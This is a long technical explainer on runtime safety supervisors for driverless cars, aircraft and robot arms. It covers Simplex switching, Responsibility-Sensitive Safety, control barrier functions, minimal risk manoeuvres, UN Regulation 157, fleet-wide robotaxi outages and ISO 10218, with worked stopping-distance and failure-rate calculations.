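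At 20 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the car could travel 2.0 m and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 34.0 m to stop, so the limit is 36.0 m. If the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, the limit rises to 47.0 m.

This version accounts for any command the network might issue. A common simplification, given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), predicts the next state only for the command the network requested. The filter passes that command on if the predicted state is safe and otherwise substitutes the backup's command.

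On a straight road, the recoverable set is a single inequality. With steering, tyre grip and other traffic, there is usually no exact formula, so engineers compute an approximation in advance. The approximation must exclude every state from which the backup would fail, so in practice it also excludes many from which the backup would succeed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that checks that look only one control period ahead need very little computing, but depend on the accuracy of the precomputed set and become conservative when that set is restrictive.

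The rule also has to specify when the network gets control back. If this happens as soon as the car is back inside the limit, the car may cross the limit again at once and keep alternating between braking and accelerating. Designers can prevent this by latching the backup, so that it keeps control until a separate release condition is met.

### An aircraft that overrules its pilot

Runtime assurance also works when the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

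Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and used the results to set the system's timing. The system normally acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

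For unmanned aircraft, the standards body ASTM International has published F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance. The first edition followed the Simplex pattern, and a later edition allowed for filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car's supervisor also has to allow for what other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They based the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

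The basic rule concerns following another car. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *b_f*. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at *a* throughout that time. It then brakes at *b_r* or harder. If the rear car starts at speed *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*, the smallest gap that prevents a collision is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

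or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the rear car's total stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with *a* = 2, *b_r* = 4 and *b_f* = 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car covers 10.25 m while accelerating to 21 m/s, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the required gap is 40.4 m. With a response time of 1.0 second, the required gap is 56.5 m. If the gap falls below the required distance, the rear car must brake at *b_r* or harder after the response time.

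Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than *b_f* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers collisions in the direction of travel.

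The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 m would be enough. But if the front car might stop instantly, for example by hitting a stationary lorry, the rear car would need 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that planning for instant stops would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to help set the values.

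RSS guarantees only that a car won't cause a collision, so the car can still be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from steering into it. RSS also allows a car with a green light to proceed as if a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay there. If she steps out when it is too late to brake, the car will hit her but is not responsible under RSS.

### Control barrier functions

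With a switch, the network has full control until the limit, and then the backup brakes hard. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections to start earlier. It is a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is positive inside a recoverable region and zero at its edge. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, one choice is

h = d − v² / 2b

which is the distance that would be left over after braking to a stop. At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's request that satisfies

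h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much of the remaining margin the car may use up in one step.

Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and recalculates every 0.1 seconds with *γ* = 0.1. It needs 40 m to stop. When the obstacle is 58 m away, *h* is 18 m, so the next value must be at least 16.2 m. If the car held its speed, *h* would fall to 16.0 m, so the filter brakes at about 0.5 m/s². The required braking rises as the car approaches the obstacle, but never exceeds 5 m/s². A simple switch with the same brakes would let the car continue at 20 m/s until the obstacle was about 42 m away, then brake at the full 5 m/s².

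Finding a suitable *h* for real traffic is difficult. Zheng and colleagues point out that if *h* is invalid, an aggressive cut-in can leave the filter with no permitted command. One remedy is to derive *h* from a fixed backup manoeuvre, so that at least one permitted command always exists under the stated assumptions. But this usually certifies only some of the states from which the vehicle could recover.

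No choice of *h* helps if an obstacle first appears 30 m ahead, because the car needs 40 m to stop. The guarantee also depends on an accurate physical model. If ice reduces the available braking from 5 to 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 100 m, and a filter still set for dry tarmac will let the car get much too close.

### Always keeping a checked way to stop

The computer can check one escape route at a time instead of describing every recoverable state in advance. In the procedure set out by Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor predicts where the car will be after the network's next command. It then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there, such as braking to a stop in lane, and checks that the whole manoeuvre stays within the safety limits and ends in a state where the car can remain safely. If the check succeeds, the car carries out the command and stores the manoeuvre. If it fails, the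 car follows the last manoeuvre that passed.

The car always has a fail-safe trajectory that the monitor has already checked. The software that proposes these trajectories doesn't need to be trustworthy, and could even be another neural network, because if the monitor rejects a bad proposal, the car still has the stored trajectory.

The monitor must test closely spaced positions along the car's path. At 15 m/s, positions half a second apart are 7.5 m apart, so a pedestrian could stand between two of them without touching the car at either. The monitor must also allow for people moving. Braking from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² takes three seconds, and in that time a pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s could reach anywhere within 6 m. On a narrow street with people on both pavements, these areas cover the road. At 5 m/s the car stops in one second and the distance shrinks to 2 m, so the check may force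 the car to drive at that speed even though hardly anyone on the pavement will step out.

### Commands that are safe now but doom the task

A delivery robot with 3 km of battery range could accept a 4 km detour and run out of power on a level crossing. A supervisor that checks only for collisions would approve the detour if the robot never came near an obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a monitor for such cases in a simple motorway simulator, where the vehicle must pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a budget.

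One experiment tested a monitor by injecting faults into a vehicle's high-level commands, such as telling it to skip a checkpoint. Before each command took effect, the monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer finish its task. A fallback controller then kept the vehicle in its lane and slowed it down. Over 108 runs per method, the success rate was 44% without a monitor, 44% with a Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety, and 73% with the new monitor (each ± about 9 percentage points). Entries into restricted zones fell from 31% to 15%.

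Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. The success rate was 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of commands, with no clear trend as the number of steps increased. These rates probably come from only six runs per setting, since all the reported success rates are multiples of one sixth.

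In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but was not enough, and 24 of them involved a breach of driving safety. The monitor had predicted the results of the planner's command but had not checked whether the fallback could recover from the state that command would produce. The Simplex rule requires that check.

### Argus and end-to-end driving

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested a supervisor called Argus on three end-to-end driving networks: TCP, UniAD and VAD. Argus uses a separate network to turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. It uses this map and the driving network's planned path to predict where everything will be over the next three seconds. It enlarges each vehicle's predicted outline to allow for errors, up to twice the original size for other vehicles.

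In the main setting for UniAD, a driving network, Argus takes over if about four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has stalled. A conventional program then steers around static obstacles and adjusts the speed to whatever is ahead. UniAD regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

Wang and colleagues ran each system on 220 short simulated routes full of hazards and repeated every experiment five times. They also tested Argus with perfect information about the scene, taken from the simulator. The table gives the share of short routes completed in time and without a violation.

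| Driving network | Alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect scene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% |

Argus roughly halved collisions, from an average of 9.9 per kilometre to 4.8, which is still very high even for routes designed to cause trouble. No system completed any of the 20 longer routes, with or without Argus. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 150% in driving score, is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on the long ones, where scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100.

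Wang and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of the car's motion. The speed formula in their backup uses a braking parameter of 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on dry tarmac, so the guarantee would need new parameters and would have to be checked again before it could apply to a real car.

### When the supervisor has the same blind spot

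The main objection to all these methods is that the supervisor may rely on the same degraded perception as the controller it supervises. At the pedestrian crossing, both could take their list of objects from the detector that missed the woman in the glare. The supervisor would then compute a correct stopping distance to a different obstacle, or find no obstacle, and approve the acceleration.

Small sensor errors can also lead to a collision. If the sensors in the RSS example report a gap of 41 m when the true gap is 37 m, the supervisor will not intervene, because the required gap is 40.4 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as weakly as the rule allows, they will collide at about 5 m/s.

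The Argus experiment gives some direct evidence of how much imperfect perception weakens a supervisor. With its own camera-based map, Argus missed 5.8% of the violations it should have acted on, compared with 3.0% with perfect scene data. It kept nearly three-quarters of the improvement in completed routes that perfect data made possible, so in that test a supervisor with imperfect perception was much better than none. But the simulated cameras were working normally, and Wang and colleagues exclude sensor faults from the design. The result therefore provides little evidence about a car whose cameras are dirty, blinded or misaligned, which is the case where the objection is strongest.

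Even a small share of common failures matters, as with the motor controller and its monitor when they shared a power supply. Suppose the driving channel and the supervising channel each fail 10⁻⁴ times an hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as low sun, that disables both, these shared failures alone occur at a rate of

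0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

A fleet that drives 3 million hours a year would have about three double failures a year instead of one every 33 years. Cutting the shared portion from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that number almost tenfold, while making each channel ten times as reliable against its separate faults would hardly change it.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and the shared portion could be much higher for two networks trained on similar images. The 10⁻⁸ figure also assumes that a failed channel is down for only an hour. If a broken supervisor goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours at a time, it is unavailable about 9% of the time, and the driving channel will fail while the supervisor is down about 9 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That is higher than the rate of common-cause failures, so the supervisor needs regular tests of its own.

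Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proposal depends on the same assumption. They aim for 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, want every object to be detected by at least two independent sensing subsystems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. That is plausible if the subsystems fail independently, because by the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 hours without a failure supports a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each subsystem, and multiplying two such rates gives about 10⁻⁹. But if 1% of failures were shared, the joint rate could be 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the target. The same 100,000 hours would probably contain no shared failure, so the recordings couldn't rule this out.

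### What independence and caution cost

The most direct solution is to give the supervisor its own sensors. If the driving network uses cameras, a supervisor with radar and lidar could detect the woman despite the glare. The supervisor also needs its own power supply and computer, or it will fail when the network's do.

The car then needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, independently, and reports a nonexistent obstacle once every 100 hours. If either channel alone can make the car brake, the car misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes needlessly every 50 hours. If both have to agree, needless braking almost disappears, but the car misses about one pedestrian in 500. A supervisor meant to catch the other channel's misses must be able to brake the car on its own, so some needless braking is unavoidable.

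Diverse software can reduce shared failures further. A simpler supervisor can brake for a pedestrian without recognising her, by checking whether laser points show anything solid in the car's path. The same check would work for a carnival float, even if no network had been trained on one. But it may also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag that the network has correctly ignored. And different programs can still share a mistaken requirement, such as a list of road users that leaves out people lying on the ground.

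Conservative defaults can handle what neither channel can detect. The supervisor can treat any space it can't observe as occupied and limit the speed so that the car can stop within its sensing range. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car that can detect obstacles 40 m ahead may drive at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h). If fog cuts the range to 20 m, the limit falls to 10.8 m/s (39 km/h). The speed limit works even if the car never identifies the obstacle's type, but it requires a reliable estimate of the sensing range, which a degraded sensor can get wrong.

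More caution isn't always safer. In the main tests, about 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary. Perfect scene data reduced this only to 31%, so most of them weren't caused by bad perception. In a smaller test on ten routes with UniAD, Wang and colleagues enlarged the predicted outlines further, to as much as three times the original size for other vehicles. Argus still caught every violation, but the share of takeovers that were unnecessary rose from 33% to 57%, and route completion fell from 60% to 20%. With no enlargement, it missed a third of violations and completed 40% of routes. Ten routes are too few to determine the right margin, but they show that it can be too large as well as too small.

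Zheng and colleagues mention that a learned controller trained with a filter that corrects its mistakes may never learn to avoid them. It will then depend on the filter more than is apparent from its record, and its weaknesses will appear when the filter fails.

Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without its protection. A driverless car has no pilot, so it needs another way to end the trip when its supervisor fails.

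## What should a vehicle do when it can no longer drive safely?

When a driverless car can't finish its trip, for example because its supervisor has failed, it has to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition (MRC). The UN rules of 2026 call this a "mitigated risk condition". Switching off at speed would be more dangerous, so the car has to drive to that state, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other remaining options, and the best place it can still reach may be a bad place to stop.

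### Four ways to end a trip

The options differ mainly in how much of the vehicle still has to work.

| Option | What it still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with limits, such as a lower speed | Everything that driving needs, though at shorter range | A second fault before the trip ends |
| Pull off the road | Brakes, steering, position, a view ahead, beside and behind, and somewhere to stop | A lane change through traffic |
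| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering, position in the lane and a view ahead | A collision from behind |
| Brake at once in a straight line | Brakes | Leaving the lane on a bend, or a collision from behind |

Stops that are easier to carry out tend to leave a vehicle in worse places. For example, if spray has halved the lidar range of a robotaxi doing 30 m/s in the middle lane of a motorway, the car can slow down and drive to the next exit. If a rear radar has failed, the car can't check for a motorcycle coming up in the next lane, so moving to the hard shoulder is risky. It can still stop in its own lane, which requires only a view ahead. If the main computer has crashed, the car may have only its brakes and a stored path.

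The choice also depends on a correct diagnosis. A car that hasn't detected that its radar has failed will treat the hard shoulder as safe to reach. Pulling over can be wrong even when every part works. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

### The aim in mathematical form

A safety filter of the kind that uses a control barrier function only has to keep the vehicle inside a safe set of states. A car that circled the block forever would satisfy it. Zheng and colleagues define a fail-safe policy as one that also arrives somewhere. If *x_k* is the vehicle's state at time step *k*, there has to be a finite *K* such that

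x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K

x_k ∈ X_MRC for all k ≥ K

The first line requires the vehicle to stay within its safety limits on the way, and the second requires it to reach the MRC set and stay there. Both sets depend on what has gone wrong. For a car with working steering, *X_MRC* might contain only positions on the hard shoulder. If the steering fails, no policy can reach those positions, so designers have to either add stopping in its lane to the set or accept that the car has no valid policy.

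The definition only requires *K* to be finite, so a policy that takes an hour to stop the car would satisfy it, although many faults leave only seconds. It also assumes that a vehicle can stay in the MRC set, but a car stopped in a live lane could be hit from behind. Proofs that a safe stop is always available assume that other drivers behave as the model predicts. Zheng and colleagues warn that the manoeuvre itself might provoke a collision if they don't. They add that existing designs rarely connect these formal sets to the MRCs that regulators define.

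### Seven and a half seconds of driving

A car that brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² needs

t = v / a = 30 / 4 = 7.5 s

d = v² / 2a = 900 / 8 = 112.5 m

to stop. It covers three-quarters of that distance in the first half of the time. Throughout the stop it still has to steer and to detect anything in its path. On a bend of 500 m radius, a car that braked in a straight line would come to rest 12.5 m from its proper line, which is more than three lanes away.

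No single fault may therefore disable braking, steering, power or computing during those 7.5 seconds, so designers usually fit two of each. A second brake actuator can build up pressure if the first one fails. Two steering motors can share the work, as in the example from Stolte and colleagues. All of these need electricity, so the car needs two supplies and a switch that isolates a short circuit in one before it affects the other. The backup computer can store the last stopping path that the monitor checked and follow it, so it doesn't need to be able to drive across a city.

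Mercedes-Benz built redundant braking and steering into DRIVE PILOT, a production system that drives on motorways without constant supervision, so that the car remains controllable if a component fails. Zheng and colleagues cite it as a real-world example of redundancy, which they say gives the most robust protection but is expensive and adds a lot of weight. A redundant design also needs logic to decide which of two systems is in charge, for example by voting. That logic can fail too, and they find that papers on safety algorithms usually neglect it.

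A backup that only has to last for one stop can be fairly modest. If it fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the chance that it fails during a particular 7.5-second stop is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the car instead drove on for two hours to its depot, the chance would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a thousand times higher. This is why a car that has lost one of two steering motors should end its trip soon, even if it still drives perfectly. (The calculation assumes that the backup was working when the fault came.)

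Sensing is harder to duplicate, so some researchers have designed stops that need very little of it. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" by Jonasson and colleagues, meant for a power failure in which the vehicle loses all external positioning. It relies only on wheel speed and steering angle, so the car can't detect obstacles and drifts further off its path as it travels. If its heading estimate is off by one degree when the stop begins, the car will be about 2 m off its path after 112.5 m. Other methods place imaginary obstacles in the area that a failed sensor no longer covers, so that the car avoids that area.

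Most of this research assumes that the car detects a sensor failure immediately. But real faults are often gradual, as when calibration drifts, so the car may begin stopping late or keep switching between normal driving and fallback.

### Handing control back to a driver

A Level 3 car may also be able to fall back on the person in the driving seat. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

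When such a system detects a failure or a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over, and it has to keep driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It then has to switch on its hazard lights and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The regulation allows harder braking after a severe failure, or very briefly, for example to rouse the driver with a jolt.

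At a steady 30 m/s, the car covers 300 m during the ten seconds and another 112.5 m while braking. A system that has just detected its own fault must therefore still drive well enough for another 17.5 seconds. If the problem is foreseeable, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

Some failures are too urgent to wait 17.5 seconds. After a severe one, such as a loss of power or a brake failure, the regulation lets the car begin stopping immediately, so the driver gets less warning than after a milder failure.

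Even ten seconds may be too short. Studies cited by Brewer and colleagues suggest that drivers need about that long to return their attention to the road, so many may not have done so by the time the car is allowed to start braking. The car can also hand over control sooner. During a transition demand, the system may switch itself off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and it has confirmed that she is attentive, which only requires her to be looking mainly at the road ahead. A startled driver could do both within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane.

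The regulation also tries to ensure that the driver can respond. The system must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. When it judges her unavailable, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who passes out could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop, which at 30 m/s is at least 1.65 km. This delay is tolerable if the system is still working properly.

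The regulation requires the vehicle to stop in the place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances. It lists places ranging from an emergency lane or hard shoulder to the car's own lane. A system may be approved for speeds above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

That lane change has conditions of its own. If the sensors detect nobody behind in the next lane, the system has to assume a vehicle at the very edge of their range, approaching at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It should aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². For a car doing 80 km/h that wants to move into a slower lane on a road with a 130 km/h limit, this works out at a clear view of about 87 m to the rear. If the car has already slowed to 60 km/h, it needs about 124 m. A car that brakes first and looks for a way across afterwards may find that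 it is too slow to change lanes. (For a move onto a hard shoulder, the assumed vehicle is slower and the distance shorter.)

### Two Teslas in live lanes

In October 2025, two people died in Teslas that had stopped on American motorways. On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4*, two lorries were approaching in the same lane. One changed lanes in time, but the other swerved and still struck the back of the car, which ran off the road and hit the first lorry. On 31 October, shortly after 3 am, a Ford pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona.

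Software's possible role emerged ten months later, when Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a redacted report that Tesla had filed with the US regulator NHTSA. Electrek also matched the Mesa crash to a redacted Tesla report, which lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped in a freeway lane in clear weather. Popa (2026) says in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Florida report gives the same details, and that Tesla blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and the operating area in both reports.

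Nothing public explains why the cars stopped. "Engaged" means only that assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, as TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out. The software might have braked for an obstacle that didn't exist. It might have slowed to a halt because the driver had stopped responding, in which case the cars stopped in lane much as a designer would specify. A driver could also have stopped the car. Electrek claims that Tesla's data can explain the Florida stop. That may be true of the data Tesla has withheld, but the published data can't explain it.

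The reason a car has stopped in its lane hardly matters to the traffic behind it. A lorry driver at 25 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 100 m to stop. If he first notices an unlit car at 60 m, he hits it at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If the car has its hazard lights on and he notices them from 300 m, he has eight seconds to spare. The safety of a stop in lane therefore depends on other drivers seeing the car and reacting in time, which the car's designers can influence only a little.

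### When a whole fleet stops

One robotaxi blocking a lane is a nuisance, but the cars in a fleet share their software and a control centre, so one event can stop many of them together. If the stops were independent, two at once would be uncommon even in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each blocked a lane for ten minutes in every 1,000 hours of driving. An average of 0.17 cars would be blocking a lane at any moment.

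On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

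A backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 workers answer requests from cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 40 requests a minute, which is plenty when only 10 arrive. If a power cut raises arrivals to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait five minutes for a reply that used to take 30 seconds.

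Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand, according to city records described in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed a fire crew by several minutes on its way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

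Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. That instruction suggests that many of the cars could have reached a better stopping place earlier. Others were stuck because robotaxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

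Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and request human confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests in the next power cut, though it also removes a human check from some of the crossings. It helps less in other kinds of emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after the fleet's response to the blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that it will handle an earthquake properly.

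A larger simultaneous halt followed in China on 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Some passengers were stranded for hours, Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The police knew of no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences. They had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

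The most likely explanation comes from the press, not investigators. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. The column gives no source, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times asked in April. If the column is right, each car did what its designers intended, and the danger came from a hundred of them stopping at once on ring roads and other main routes.

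A vehicle can also run out of energy while stopped. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes about a dozen Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco traffic on 4 July 2026, some of which ran out of battery and were towed away. This was a local jam rather than a failure of the fleet, but an electric car with a flat battery can no longer pull over when ordered to.

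### What remote staff can and can't do

Remote assistance works best when a car has already stopped and its systems are working, but it can't determine how to proceed. A worker may recognise at a glance that a police officer is waving the car through, or that the cones ahead mark a route around roadworks. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that Waymo's staff can see live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect. They use these to respond to the car's request for help, while the car continues to control its own driving.

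A remote operator can't take over an emergency stop. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and she reacts in 1.5 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 54 m before her command has any effect, and a slower connection increases that distance. She also depends on the car's own sensors, so glare or a misaligned camera can mislead her too. Her approval then adds no independent evidence.

The event that makes a car need remote help can also make its connection fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. The power cut therefore led to many requests for help and made them harder to answer. A company that employs enough people for an average day will also have too few when hundreds of cars need help at once.

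Designers can limit the damage by making every remote approval expire. If the shuttle at the roadworks had to receive a fresh confirmation every second, it would stop within moments of losing the link instead of following an old approval into the path of the digger. A vehicle could also keep moving after losing its link. Zheng and colleagues cite a system for remotely piloted aircraft that, when the radio fails, keeps following the pilot's last commands but changes them only as much as needed to stay within a permitted area.

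According to the 凤凰网 column, a draft national standard that China completed in June 2026 would require a vehicle to handle the situation with its on-board system when communications are unstable or remote help fails. The column also reports that the cars in Wuhan acted on their own when they lost the link, so the rule will change little if regulators accept stopping in a live lane as a reasonable response.

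## How do robot safety standards handle a failing controller?

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop immediately, whereas a driverless car has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place. The classical approach to robot safety relies on this. Engineers add a separate safety function, with its own sensors and processors, that limits the arm's speed, force and working space or cuts its power, whatever the main controller commands. They don't try to show that the main controller always makes good decisions. The safety function resembles the supervisors that overrule a learned controller in a car, but its limits are much simpler.

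### One arm in a guarded cell

Suppose a fenced robot arm moves 20 kg castings from a conveyor to a pallet. A safety controller reads a switch on the gate and the position sensors in the arm's joints. A software bug sends the arm towards the gate at 2 m/s just as a technician opens it. The safety controller stops the arm because the gate is open, without needing to find the bug. If the gate had stayed closed, the safety controller would have stopped the arm at a position limit.

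IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints, and the casting gets a hard jolt |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine down, then the power goes off | The arm slows along its planned path, then the brakes hold it |
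| 2 | The motors slow the machine down and keep their power | The arm holds still under power, ready to resume |

A category 1 stop is gentler, but it depends on motor controls that may themselves be faulty. If they work and slow the arm at 5 m/s², it stops within 0.4 m. If they don't respond, a timer that cuts the power after 0.5 seconds lets the arm travel 1 m before the brakes engage. A safety controller that checks whether the arm is slowing down could cut the power after 0.1 seconds, when the arm has moved 0.2 m.

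The stopping time also determines the layout of the cell. Designers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop after the gate opens, the fitter can cover 0.8 m, so the gate has to be at least that far from anything the arm can reach.

The safety function can fail too, so ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, using performance levels from a to e. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, gives default levels for particular functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of these levels.

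| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Examples from ISO 10218 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Protective stop when someone opens the gate; reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |

If 1,000 of these cells each run for 6,000 hours a year with gate stops at the weak end of level d, about six stops will fail dangerously each year. A failed stop can injure someone only if they rely on it before a test reveals the fault. Level d allows 10 to 100 times the rate of dangerous failures allowed by the 10⁻⁸ target for the most critical car functions, which seems reasonable for a cell that people seldom enter.

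Designers often reach performance level d with two channels. The gate switch has two contacts, each wired to its own processor, and either processor can stop the arm. If the contacts disagree, the arm stops. This comparison is easy because a gate is either open or closed.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application and the cell around it. ISS's *Robotics* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists the 2011 edition of Part 1 as withdrawn. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows both parts can therefore presume that a robot meets the directive's requirements on the points the standards cover.

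The 2011 edition required level d for all safety-related control functions, in an architecture that no single fault could disable. According to IBF Solutions, designers can now either accept the default level for each function or justify a different one with a more comprehensive risk assessment. The new edition also relaxes the requirements for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric, which makes industrial robots, gives the limits for this class as 10 kg, 50 newtons of force and 250 mm/s.

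Robots may also share their space with people. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, points out that only a robot's application, not the robot itself, can now count as collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

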